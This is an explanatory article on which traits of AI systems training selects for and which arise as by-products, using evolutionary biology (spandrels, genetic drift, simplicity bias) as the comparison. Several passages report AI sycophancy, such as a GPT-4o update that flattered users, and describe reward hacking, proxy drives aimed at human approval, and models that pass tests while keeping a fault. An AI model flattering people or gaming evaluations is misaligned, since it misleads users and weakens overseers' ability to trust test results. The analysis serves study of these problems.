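# Traits That Training Does Not Select For: By-products and Inductive Biases in AI Systems

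## What a training objective selects and what it leaves open

Developers of AI systems write very little of a system's behaviour by hand. They choose a score to raise or lower, such as the error in predicting text, and a training process adjusts the system to improve that score. Some traits of the finished system exist because they improved the score. Others exist because the system's design or the update procedure made them likely, because they came along with a trait that improved the score, or by chance. Biologists have long argued over the same division in organisms, where natural selection explains some traits but not others. In AI the division matters mainly for prediction. Someone who knows only the training objective can say roughly what a system will do on cases like those in training, but much less about what it will do elsewhere.

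### How training works

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted links. As Griffiths, Lake and colleagues explain in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), each unit's activation depends on the weighted sum of the activations that feed into it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until given inputs lead to suitable outputs. The largest networks have trillions of weights. Designers fix the layout of units and links, called the architecture, in advance, and training changes only the weights.

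The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. Each step computes how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, estimates the gradient, ∇L(θ), from a small random batch of examples each time. Engineers call the update procedure the optimizer.

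Language models go through this in stages. In pretraining the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as

J(θ) = E[ Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ],

which is the log-probability that the model assigns to each token that really came next, summed over a text and averaged over the corpus. Supervised fine-tuning continues with the same kind of loss on a much smaller set of example answers. Reinforcement learning works differently. The model samples answers of its own, a reward function R gives each one a score, and training raises the expected score, E[R(x)], over the model's own outputs. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), the reward encodes human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Because only sampled answers receive a score, reinforcement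 learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", as *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it. Whatever the earlier stages made likely therefore limits what the reward can select.

### Two rules that fit the same cases

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces machine learning with the example of a buyer choosing mangoes at a market stall in Groningen. The buyer records each mango's colour from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown) and its softness from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy), and wants to predict which mangoes will be good. Suppose the buyer has tasted four mangoes and picks up a fifth.

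| Mango | Colour | Softness | Taste | Rule A: good if colour is above 0.5 | Rule B: good if softness is above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | good | good | good |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | good | good | good |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | bad | bad | bad |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | bad | bad | bad |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | unknown | bad | good |

Both rules classify all four tasted mangoes correctly, but they disagree about the fifth. This is an example of underdetermination, in which several solutions fit the training data equally well. More data of the same kind would not show which rule is right. If every fruit on the stall is either brown and soft or green and hard, both rules will still fit equally well after a thousand more tastings.

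There are usually far more than two candidates. Three yes-or-no features make eight kinds of fruit. After the buyer has tasted four kinds, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the other four, and all sixteen fit the evidence perfectly. For any one untasted kind, eight of the sixteen give "good" and eight give "bad", so fit alone cannot determine which label is correct.

Large systems have the same problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. In each field, they trained predictors that did equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The predictors performed differently on stress tests, which are inputs chosen to probe one particular behaviour, even when the training runs differed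 only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underdetermination from a more familiar failure. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in its training images, so a classifier that ignored them would have scored worse. Because the objective itself favours this fault, identically trained copies should share it, whereas underdetermination allows them to differ.

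Two networks can perform equally well on the training set but behave differently on new inputs. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) attribute this to essentially different internal algorithms for computing answers. They present this as a position and grant that the mathematics connecting internal structure to behaviour on new inputs is still missing.

### Inductive bias

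The learner always gives some answer for the fifth mango, so something must lead it to choose that answer over the others. Inductive bias is everything about a learning process that makes it favour some equally good solutions over others. Griffiths and colleagues illustrate it with a learner who hears that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. The evidence supports both "3,4 -> 5", from a learner who took the string to be about counting, and "3,4 -> 3", from a learner who reused characters from the example.

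A bias can work by restriction or by preference, a distinction that Sterkenburg and colleagues take from the older literature. A buyer who never writes down colour has restricted the candidates, so Rule A is out of reach. A preference instead favours some of the available candidates over others. Suppose a very small network computes the score w₁(colour − 0.5) + w₂(softness − 0.5) and calls a mango good when the score is positive. If both weights start at zero and the network is trained by gradient descent with a standard smooth loss, the weights grow together, because colour and softness are symmetric in the four tasted mangoes. The fifth mango then scores w(−0.3 + 0.4), which is positive, so the network calls it good. Suppose instead that the network starts with a large weight on colour and none on softness, and training stops as soon as all four mangoes are classified correctly. They already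 are, so training stops at once, and the network calls the fifth mango bad. Both runs use the same data and architecture, so the difference comes from the starting weights and the stopping rule.

Every learner needs such a bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) restates the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that no algorithm generalises well on most of the functions that could have produced the data. It adds that a learner cannot avoid this need by learning a good bias from experience, because learning a bias also requires an initial bias. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) concludes that the practical question about any bias is what kind of data it suits.

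When a model is trained in several stages, the bias of a later stage includes the effects of earlier stages. Griffiths and colleagues note that a pretrained network can have entirely different inductive biases from one that starts from scratch. Pretraining data is therefore the evidence in the first stage and part of the bias in all the later ones.

*The Gold in Bias* (2026) describes an inductive bias as a built-in assumption that is not necessarily harmful or a sign of error. It gives the example of convolutional networks, an image architecture that assumes spatial locality, roughly that nearby pixels belong together. An inductive bias need not be a prejudice, the everyday meaning of "bias", or a systematic error in human judgement, such as anchoring on the first number one hears, which psychologists call a cognitive bias. The same work describes a company that trains a hiring model on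 its past hires, who are mostly men from a few universities. If that model marks women down because doing so fits the company's records, the training objective has favoured the prejudice directly, and inductive bias isn't needed to explain it.

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

In a 1984 book, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober used a child's toy to draw the distinction that sorts these cases, between selection *of* and selection *for*. *From Toys to Games* (Luque 2016) describes the toy, which has four platforms with holes that get narrower at each level down. Balls of various sizes and colours start on the top platform. After some shaking, only the smallest have reached the bottom, and these all happen to be green. There was selection *of* green balls, but the selection was *for* small size, because colour did nothing to get the balls to the bottom.

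Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, uses causation to distinguish selection of a trait from selection for it. Selection of a trait means only that individuals with the trait have higher average fitness than individuals without it. Selection for a trait means that having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better than they would with the alternatives present in the population. Because hearts that pump blood also make a thumping noise, the two traits spread together, but only the pumping helped organisms survive and reproduce.

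Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that a mindless process cannot tell apart two traits that always occur together, so claims that it selected for one of them are never true. Sober (2010) replies in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* that the process does not need to tell them apart. The claim that a trait was selected for is a causal claim, which experiments can test. An experimenter could stop one animal's heart from pumping while it still thumps, muffle another's while it still pumps, and see which animal suffers. This reply seems right, and it also applies to neural networks, where the update rule is as mindless as natural selection and experimenters can intervene far more easily than in animals.

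Gradient descent normally keeps a single network and changes it, so the sieve misleads in suggesting that selection works by throwing things out. Luque's picture is better. In each generation, each blue ball adds two copies of itself and each red ball adds one, so by the fourth generation there are 27 blue balls and 8 red. Blueness has been selected for even though no ball has disappeared. In a network, pieces of computation grow or shrink instead of groups of balls. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris call computations that influence what the system does "cognitive patterns" in their December 2025 essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. If picking up litter earns reward, training strengthens the circuits that led to that behavior.

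A *selected trait* of an AI system is one that became stronger because it improved the score on the training objective. A *by-product* is a trait that is present for any other reason. By-products may be important or unimportant, and they can be useful, harmless or dangerous.

Sober's mention of alternatives matters when applying these definitions because a trait can be selected relative to one alternative but not another. Suppose a network learns to judge mangoes by softness, and judging by colour would also have been perfect on the four mangoes in its training data. Relying on softness gave a lower loss than guessing, so it was selected relative to guessing. It was not selected relative to relying on colour, which would have given the same loss. The objective explains why the network has a rule that works on the training data, and inductive bias or chance explains why that rule uses softness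 rather than colour. Many disputes about whether training "selected" a trait depend on which comparison the speaker has in mind.

### Selected by which process

Whether a trait is a by-product depends on the training objective, regardless of what developers want. Suppose a certain word is misspelled one time in ten in the training text. The prediction loss on that word is lowest when the model gives the misspelling a probability of exactly 0.1, and the average loss is then about 0.33 (in natural logarithms). A model that spelled better, giving the misspelling a probability of 0.001, would have an average loss of about 0.69, more than twice as high. Gradient descent therefore pushes the model towards the misspelling, and likewise towards the flattery, errors and prejudices in the text. Pretraining selects for habits copied from the training text even if nobody wanted them. If the misspelling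 then survives a round of reinforcement learning that never scores spelling, reinforcement learning did not select it.

"Selected" therefore always means "selected by this process", and in reinforcement learning the process could be at least two things, the reward that developers intended or the reward that their software computed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a clear case in which the two differed. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The reward was meant to encourage a playful style, but in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it also tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The habit was a by-product of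 playfulness relative to the intended reward, but a selected trait of the Nerdy personality relative to the computed one.

The actual reward is a better guide to what training selects for than the developers' intention, because the weight updates depend only on the reward. The two often differ. Many developers take their reward from a preference model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would choose. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that such models often give too much weight to surface features that were only weakly associated with human choices in their training data.

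Developers also select traits when they decide which model to release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as alternating between further training and tests until the results meet their specifications. Mallen and Shlegeris treat this iteration as a separate selection process, which can work against the reward. It can also reinforce the reward's mistakes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that on April 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. It began to withdraw the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers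 had thought the model slightly off, but favourable results in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users, persuaded the company to launch. The clicks selected for pleasing answers during training, and the A/B tests may have done so again at release, though a good overall result does not show which trait users liked. Release decisions can also select for a trait that arose by chance in one training run, if developers choose that run over others because of the trait.

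Mallen and Shlegeris group every cause other than selection under "implicit priors", a term they concede is something of a catch-all. An architecture can make some functions, often simple ones, far more common than others across the possible settings of the weights, even before training. Optimizers differ in which of the equally good solutions they reach. Networks learn some features early, and an early feature that already does the job can keep a later one from developing. Random seeds and the order of the data make otherwise identical runs develop differently. Some internal features result from the way the network is built, as spandrels, the triangular spaces beside an arch, result from building arches. Linked traits share mechanisms with a rewarded behaviour and strengthen along with it. Training on a narrow task, or on the outputs of another model, can even shift traits that have no evident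 connection with the task. Several of these causes usually act on the same model at once, and separating them from selection requires experiments like Sober's with the heart, which change one trait and hold the other fixed.

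## Evolution without selection, and how far the comparison holds

Darwin called natural selection "the main, but not the exclusive means of modification", a line that Gould and Lewontin (1979) quoted in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. Biologists have worked out in some detail how a trait can become common without helping its bearers survive or reproduce. Four causes matter most for a comparison with AI: structural by-products, genetic drift, linkage between traits, and limits on the variation organisms produce. Some of these have close counterparts in neural network training. People also cite evolution as evidence that training will give AI systems goals nobody intended, and the strength of that argument depends partly on how similar evolution and training are.

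### By-products of structure

The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on round arches, which leave a tapering triangular space, called a spandrel, wherever two of them meet. Setting a dome on round arches always creates these spaces, and the artists decorated them afterwards. Each of the four spandrels holds a mosaic of an evangelist above a biblical river, which fits so well that a visitor might think the builders made the space for the picture. Biologists now use "spandrel" for a trait that exists because of how a body is built, whether or not it later becomes useful.

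The human chin is a common example. Gould and Lewontin describe it as the product of two growth fields in the lower jaw, not as a separate trait with its own purpose. *Low internal air space in plants with crassulacean acid metabolism*, which applies the idea to leaves, describes the chin as a possible side effect of shrinking muscles and teeth.

A trait's present use is therefore weak evidence of why it evolved. A museum label in Boston suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny front legs to get up from lying down. Gould and Lewontin don't doubt that the animal used them for something, but its ancestors had longer front legs, which may have shrunk as a by-product of growth in the head and hind legs.

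### Drift

Chance also changes populations. Some animals leave more offspring than others through luck alone, so the share of each gene variant changes randomly from generation to generation, and a variant can spread to every member of the population without being useful. Motoo Kimura made this the basis of his neutral theory in *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968). Comparisons of proteins between species implied that mammals had replaced about one nucleotide, a single letter of DNA, every two years. But J. B. S. Haldane had estimated that selection could replace a gene variant only about once in 300 generations, so Kimura concluded that most replacements must be nearly neutral, making almost no difference to survival or reproduction.

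The theory's best-known result takes only a few steps. Take a population of N animals with two copies of each gene, which makes 2N copies. If each copy has a chance μ of gaining a new neutral mutation in each generation, the population gains 2Nμ of them per generation on average. Each new mutation starts as one copy among 2N. If one follows the gene far enough into the future, every copy in the population will descend from just one of today's 2N copies. Since the mutation is neutral, its copy is as likely as any other to be that ancestor, so its chance of spreading to the whole population, which geneticists call fixation, is 1/(2N). The rate K at which neutral mutations replace older variants is then

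K = 2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ.

The rate at which neutral mutations spread through a whole population does not depend on the population's size. If the mutation rate μ is one in a million, a population of 1,000 gains a new neutral mutation in the gene every 500 generations on average, and each has a one in 2,000 chance of spreading to every member. A population of a million gains two per generation, but each has only a one in two million chance. In both populations, a new version of the gene replaces the old one about once in a million generations.

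Selection changes the odds of fixation. Let s be the fraction by which one copy of a mutation raises fitness. A formula in *Protein evolution depends on multiple distinct population size parameters* then simplifies, for an idealised population, to

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

A mutation that lowers fitness by 0.1% has 81% of a neutral mutation's chance of fixation in a population of 100, but practically no chance in a population of 10,000. *Molecular Population Genetics* (Casillas and Barbadilla, 2017) places the boundary between drift and selection at Nₑ|s| = 1, where s is the mutation's effect on fitness and Nₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same genetic diversity as the real one. Drift dominates below this value and selection above it, but the change is gradual. At exactly 1, a harmful mutation still has about 7% of the neutral chance.

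Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, shows the pattern that the theory predicts. Kimura and Tomoko Ohta estimated that its surface evolves almost ten times as fast as the inner pockets that hold its iron. Changes on the surface do less damage, so more of them are neutral. The theory concerns DNA and proteins, not body parts such as eyes or wings. Geneticists still dispute how much of the evolution of DNA and proteins it explains.

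### Linked traits and limited variation

A gene variant can also spread because of its neighbours. Nearby stretches of a chromosome usually pass to offspring together, until recombination, the exchange of pieces between paired chromosomes, separates them. When a helpful mutation spreads through a population, neutral variants beside it spread too, which geneticists call hitchhiking. The classic evidence comes from fruit flies, whose genomes contain little variation where recombination is rare. If this were because recombination causes mutations, so that these regions mutate less, then by K = μ they should also differ less between species. Casillas and Barbadilla report that they do not, and geneticists turned to hitchhiking instead. Low variation alone does not prove that a helpful mutation spread, however, because selection against harmful mutations also removes their neutral neighbours.

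Recombination can separate two neighbouring genes but not two effects of the same gene. When breeders selected mice for body size alone, brain size also changed, at a rate that implies a brain about 27% larger for a doubling of body weight. *The Elephant and the Spandrel* (Compton, Ågren and colleagues, 2024) argues that the low cancer rates of elephants may have a similar origin, in which selection in large, long-lived animals favoured better tissue upkeep in general and cancer resistance came with it. The gene BRCA2, known for its role in breast cancer, also takes part in the cell divisions that produce eggs and sperm, and even fungi have a version of it. The paper reinterprets known facts and does not test its proposal with a new experiment.

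Finally, selection can act only on the variants that organisms produce, and development produces some forms far more readily than others (a biased map from genotype to phenotype, in biologists' terms). Many groups of shellfish have diverging ribs, grooves or chevrons of colour. The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher argued that most of these patterns do nothing for the animal. Many of the coloured ones are invisible because the clam lives buried in sediment or an opaque outer layer covers its shell. Simple computer simulations of growth generate the same pattern. In a few species the pattern has become useful. One flattened clam, for example, has translucent triangles in its shell, and symbiotic algae live beneath them.

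The philosopher Rose Novick argues in *One Kind of Adaptationism* that selection can explain why a population has one form rather than another that was available, but not why it lacks a form that never appeared.

### The adaptationist replies

Gould and Lewontin criticised colleagues who, in their view, explained every trait as an adaptation and replaced each failed explanation with another of the same kind. One of their examples was a study of mountain bluebirds by David Barash, who placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away. Before the eggs were laid, the returning males attacked both the dummy and their own mates. On later visits they attacked much less, and Barash inferred that males guard against infidelity while another male could still father the chicks. But the males had seen the same dummy before and may simply have recognised it. Barash did not try the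 obvious control of first showing a male the dummy after the eggs were laid. Other researchers found no such guarding in a related species, and suggested that males there could not risk losing a mate because replacements were scarce.

Defenders of adaptationism conceded some of this. Ernst Mayr blamed careless practice, not the programme itself. John Maynard Smith welcomed the pressure to provide evidence, but held that adaptationism remained the core of biological thinking. Daniel Dennett attacked the example from Venice, arguing that builders had other ways to fill the corners under a dome, so the spandrels were a design choice. The engineer Robert Mark answered that Dennett had given too little weight to the spandrels' structural role.

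The two sides were partly defending different claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* separates. Empirical adaptationism holds that selection is enough to explain most traits. Methodological adaptationism recommends looking for adaptations first. Explanatory adaptationism holds that biology's central question is why organisms fit their surroundings so well, and that selection is the answer. If spandrels are common, they count against the empirical claim, but they do not weaken the explanatory one, since nobody has another explanation for the eye. Looking for adaptations first has led to some discoveries, such as that fever can help fight infection. To find out how common by-products are, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed testing, trait by trait, whether models with selection alone predict as well as models that add other causes. They found only four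 published analyses that met their requirements.

Biologists also disagree about which side has the burden of proof. Eugene Koonin's *Splendor and misery of adaptation* (2016) calls the spandrels argument purely qualitative and recommends neutral evolution as the starting assumption. *Consciousness at sea*, following the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, gives the opposite warning about by-products: they should not be the default explanation, and claiming one requires evidence of a developmental link to a selected trait. The two positions are compatible because drift yields numerical predictions and so can serve as a baseline, whereas calling a trait a spandrel can be as much a just-so story as calling it an adaptation.

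### Counterparts in training

The closest match is between genes with several effects and weights that serve several functions. Let T measure a trait that the objective never scores, such as how often a model uses a certain word. A step of gradient descent changes the weights by −η∇L, so to a first approximation it changes the trait by

ΔT ≈ −η ∇T · ∇L.

The change in T is zero only if the changes that lower the loss have effects on T that cancel out. Otherwise T rises or falls even though it does not help lower the loss, just as brain size changed in mice that breeders selected for body size. The two cases have the same mathematical form, and the Price equation describes the evolutionary one in general. Hitchhiking on chromosomes is a looser parallel, because networks have neither chromosomes nor recombination.

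Biased variation in evolution resembles the way training reaches some functions more easily than others. Many genotypes can lead to the same body, and many weight settings can make a network compute the same function. In both cases one can count how many genotypes or settings lead to each result, so the comparison is formal in that respect. The search differs, because mutations scatter at random around existing genotypes, whereas gradient descent follows the slope of the loss. Gradient descent may seldom reach a function even if most random weight settings would produce it.

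Noise in training is only partly like genetic drift, because it can leave neutral properties unchanged. Suppose a network's output is (w₁ + w₂)x. The difference between the two weights is neutral because it has no effect on the output. Every training example changes both weights by the same amount, so under plain gradient descent their difference never changes, however randomly the examples arrive. The frequency of a neutral gene variant, by contrast, changes randomly in any finite population. Random batches can move a weight directly only if individual examples push it in different directions.

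When training examples pull a weight in one direction on average, something like the Nₑ|s| rule applies. Let g be the average pull, σ the spread of pulls between examples, B the number of examples in a batch and η the learning rate. If g and σ stay roughly constant, then after t steps the average pull has moved the weight by ηgt and noise has moved it by about ησ√(t/B), so the pull dominates once t exceeds σ²/(Bg²). With σ = 1 and g = 0.01, that takes 100 steps in batches of 100 examples and 10,000 steps in batches of one. Large batches reduce noise somewhat as large populations reduce drift. The parallel is only suggestive, however, because a weight is not one of 2N competing copies and never reaches fixation, so K = μ has no equivalent.

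The comparison with spandrels is also only suggestive, since no shared equation supports it, but clear examples exist. A language model's probabilities for the next token must add up to one. If training makes one token more likely, the others must become less likely in total, even if training never rewarded or penalized them. Dennett's objection applies here too. Engineers chose that kind of output and could have chosen another, so a feature of a network is unavoidable only given a particular design.

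### The argument from evolution to unintended goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that building superhuman AI with present methods would probably end in human extinction. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws a prediction about AI goals from evolution. A squirrel that stored nuts in order to have descendants would need to understand winter, food, mating and the links between them. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive the winter long before any of them had a brain capable of this, so selection produced a plain urge to hoard. The human taste for sugar arose in a similar way. Sweetness used to go with nutrition, and a link between taste buds and pleasure was easier to evolve than a concept of healthy food. Now that people can manufacture sweets, sweetness is no longer a reliable sign of nutrition.

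Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent likewise strengthens whatever mechanism most easily produces better behaviour right away. AI systems would then acquire many shallow drives that match the objective in training but depart from it once the systems are more intelligent and have more options. They add that avoiding shallow drives would not be enough, because the training data fit "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" equally well.

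Natural selection favoured a taste for sugar over indifference to food, but not over a desire for nutrition that would have led to the same meals. Selection could have produced either, and the taste for sugar arose because it was easier to build. Flattery, Yudkowsky and Soares's main AI example, supports the argument less well. They note that training often reinforced it, as the click-based reward did in GPT-4o. Flattery is therefore evidence that developers can reward the wrong thing, but it provides little evidence about which drives appear when the reward does not distinguish between them.

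Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 that the analogy compares the wrong processes. Evolution shaped the genome, which sets up how the brain learns and what it innately finds rewarding, and people then learn their particular desires during their lives. Training a network, by contrast, directly adjusts the weights that produce its behaviour. People who love ice cream have eaten it and found it rewarding, so their desire doesn't show how a mind trained only on ancestral food would respond to something new. The objection seems right about ice cream, but the innate reward for sweetness was still a proxy for nutrition, and developers who write a reward function face the same problem when they choose what to reward.

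Kaj Sotala, another critic, accepts that behaviour may depart from its original target by some unknown amount in new conditions, but not that evolution shows a catastrophic departure to be the default. Evolution never pushed steadily towards one goal. Bacteria may benefit from making a toxin in some conditions and from not making it in others, whereas AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, was always rewarded for winning. People also still want much of what their ancestors wanted. A defender of the analogy replied that abstract drives such as curiosity and the fear of death do not prescribe particular actions, so old drives can lead to radically new behaviour, such as the eradication of smallpox. Sotala answered that ancient people would have understood that project and cheered it on. They may have, but they would have judged it by drives they shared with the people who carried it out, so human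 history cannot show whether humans would approve of what an AI's drives lead to in new conditions.

A third critic prefers to compare training with selective breeding, because breeders, like developers, choose both the conditions and the standard of success. Breeders weren't trying to maximise dogs' genetic fitness in every possible environment, so the fair test is whether dogs behave as breeders wanted. They mostly do, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The same critic concedes that a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might still remake the world in ways that people would hate. The comparison is therefore encouraging about how AI systems will behave in conditions like those of their training, but much less informative about very different conditions.

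### How much the differences matter

Yudkowsky and Soares expect complications from any method of growing a superintelligence, "including methods that have no direct parallel in biology". Listing differences between evolution and AI training therefore doesn't refute their conclusion, but evolution also can't supply most of the support for it. Evolution is a single case in which strong selection for reproduction produced minds that want other things, which proves that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

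One difference is that gradient descent directs its updates toward lower loss. Mutations occur without regard to their usefulness, and even one that raises fitness by 1% has only about a 2% chance of spreading through the whole population. Gradient descent loses far fewer useful changes, so it should remove traits that raise the loss more reliably than evolution removes harmful ones. This weakens the comparison with drift. But the problem of underdetermination remains, because a gradient contains information only about the loss. If two drives would produce identical scores on every training case, it gives no reason to prefer the one developers intended.

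The order in which concepts and motives arise seems more important. Squirrels hoard by instinct because evolution had to motivate them before any brain could represent the purpose of hoarding. By the time reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned from text what helpfulness and human welfare are, so training can attach behaviour to those concepts directly. But it could instead attach behaviour to human approval, a concept the model has also learned.

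Training also normally changes a single network rather than a breeding population, so no variants compete within a run, though developers recreate a small population when they train several versions and keep the best. Chance can matter more in a single lineage. If a pretrained model has an accidental feature, every model that developers fine-tune from it starts out with that feature, much as the whole population of an island inherits the genes of a few settlers.

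Developers can also test a model, change the reward and train it again, whereas natural selection has no equivalent process. This is probably the best reason to expect that AI training can do better than evolution did, but it helps only with faults that someone notices. OpenAI began withdrawing a flattering version of GPT-4o within three days of its release, but the company's own A/B tests had favoured the update beforehand. Retraining a model until a fault no longer shows up in tests also selects for passing those tests, and a model that still shows the fault elsewhere will pass as well as one that has lost it.

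## Why networks favour simple functions before any training

A new network starts with random weights, so it computes some function of its inputs even before training. If an engineer set up a million networks with the same architecture, a few functions would turn up much more often than others, and in most standard architectures these are simple ones. Training then rules out the functions that do not fit the data. Among those that do fit, the ones that were common at the start may still be the most likely result.

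### From weights to functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map as the rule that maps each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. A single unit with two inputs shows how uneven this map can be. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and let the unit output 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. Both weights come from the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero, so each is equally likely to be positive or negative.

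The input (0, 0) always gives 0. The output for (1, 0) depends on the sign of w₁, the output for (0, 1) on the sign of w₂, and the output for (1, 1) on the sign of w₁ + w₂. If the two weights have different signs, the one with the larger absolute value determines the sign of the sum, and each weight is equally likely to be the larger one.

| Weights | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | Function | Probability |
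|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both positive | 1 | 1 | 1 | OR | 1/4 |
| both negative | 0 | 0 | 0 | always 0 | 1/4 |
| w₁ positive and larger, w₂ negative | 1 | 0 | 1 | copy x₁ | 1/8 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative and larger | 1 | 0 | 0 | x₁ but not x₂ | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive and larger, w₁ negative | 0 | 1 | 1 | copy x₂ | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative and larger | 0 | 1 | 0 | x₂ but not x₁ | 1/8 |

There are 16 functions of two binary inputs, and this unit can compute only six of them. It cannot compute AND, which outputs 1 only for (1, 1), because both weights would have to be zero or negative and still have a positive sum.

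Now suppose the training data contain two examples, which require an output of 1 for both (1, 0) and (1, 1). Only OR and "copy x₁" fit, so the data leave the output for (0, 1) open. The simplest model of training is to draw weights at random and discard every setting that gets an example wrong. The surviving settings make up 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 of the total. OR accounts for two-thirds of them and "copy x₁" for one-third, so OR is twice as likely although both fit perfectly. In general, for any function f that fits the training set S,

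P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(f) is the share of all weight settings that compute f, and P(S) is the share that fit the data. This is Bayes' rule for data without errors. P(S) is the same for every function that fits, so all the differences between them come from P(f), which depends only on the architecture and on how the engineer draws the starting weights.

The example shows a bias, but not one towards simplicity. Copying an input is surely no more complicated than OR, yet it is half as likely, and AND seems as simple as OR but never occurs. The link with simplicity is a statistical tendency that appears in maps with very many possible outputs.

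### Why common outputs are simple

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, consider any map from inputs to outputs and ask how likely a random input is to produce a particular output x. They derive an upper bound:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b).

K̃(x) is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of x, which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x. No method can compute the exact value for every x, so researchers usually compress x and measure the length of the result. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper limit on an output's probability.

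Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain the idea with monkeys at keyboards. A monkey typing at random on a keyboard with M keys produces any given text of 1,000 characters with probability 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰. But if a computer runs what the monkey types as a program, the monkey can produce a 1,000-digit string of repeated "01"s by typing a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times, which has a probability of about 1/M²¹.

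The bound holds because anyone with a description of the map can run it on every input, count how often each output appears, and list the outputs from most to least common. An output with probability P is at position 1/P or earlier on this list, since every output above it is at least as common and the probabilities add up to one. Writing down its position takes about log₂(1/P) bits. A common output can therefore always be described briefly, by the map and a small number, so an output with no short description must be rare.

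This works only if the map has a short description, because an arbitrarily complicated map could make any output common. Valle Pérez and colleagues list four further conditions. There must be far more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can have many more inputs than others, and the number of outputs must also be large. The map must be nonlinear, and it must not mainly produce strings like the digits of π, which look random to a compression program although a short program generates them. Neural networks seem to meet all five conditions. The description of their map, "put these weights into this architecture and evaluate it on every input", stays short as the number of inputs n grows, while a typical function of n yes-or-no inputs takes 2ⁿ bits to write down.

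The bound requires common outputs to be simple, but a simple output can still be rare. Even if developers can state a rule in a few words, their network may almost never compute it. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) treats having many simple but improbable outputs as a signature of this kind of bias. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, outputs far below the bound come only from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so these outputs hold a limited share of the total probability.

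### The same bias in biology

In biology the inputs are genotypes and the outputs are the forms they produce. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, simulated populations of RNA, a molecule that folds into a shape determined by its sequence. The time a population took to produce a shape was roughly inversely proportional to the share of sequences that fold into it. When two new shapes would both improve fitness, the more common one was much more likely to take over, even if the rarer one was far fitter, because the rarer one often did not arrive in time to compete.

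Many proteins assemble into symmetrical complexes, and Johnston and colleagues tested whether such symmetry could evolve without being selected for. They simulated the evolution of square tiles that stick together into larger shapes, and gave every shape made of 16 tiles the same fitness. The 17 most symmetrical shapes make up only about a millionth of the 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes, but they accounted for about 30% of the shapes that took over in the simulations. Selection explains why the shapes had 16 tiles, but not their symmetry, since an asymmetrical 16-tile shape would have been just as fit. Symmetrical shapes evolved so often because they repeat their parts, so they need fewer genetic instructions and more genotypes produce them.

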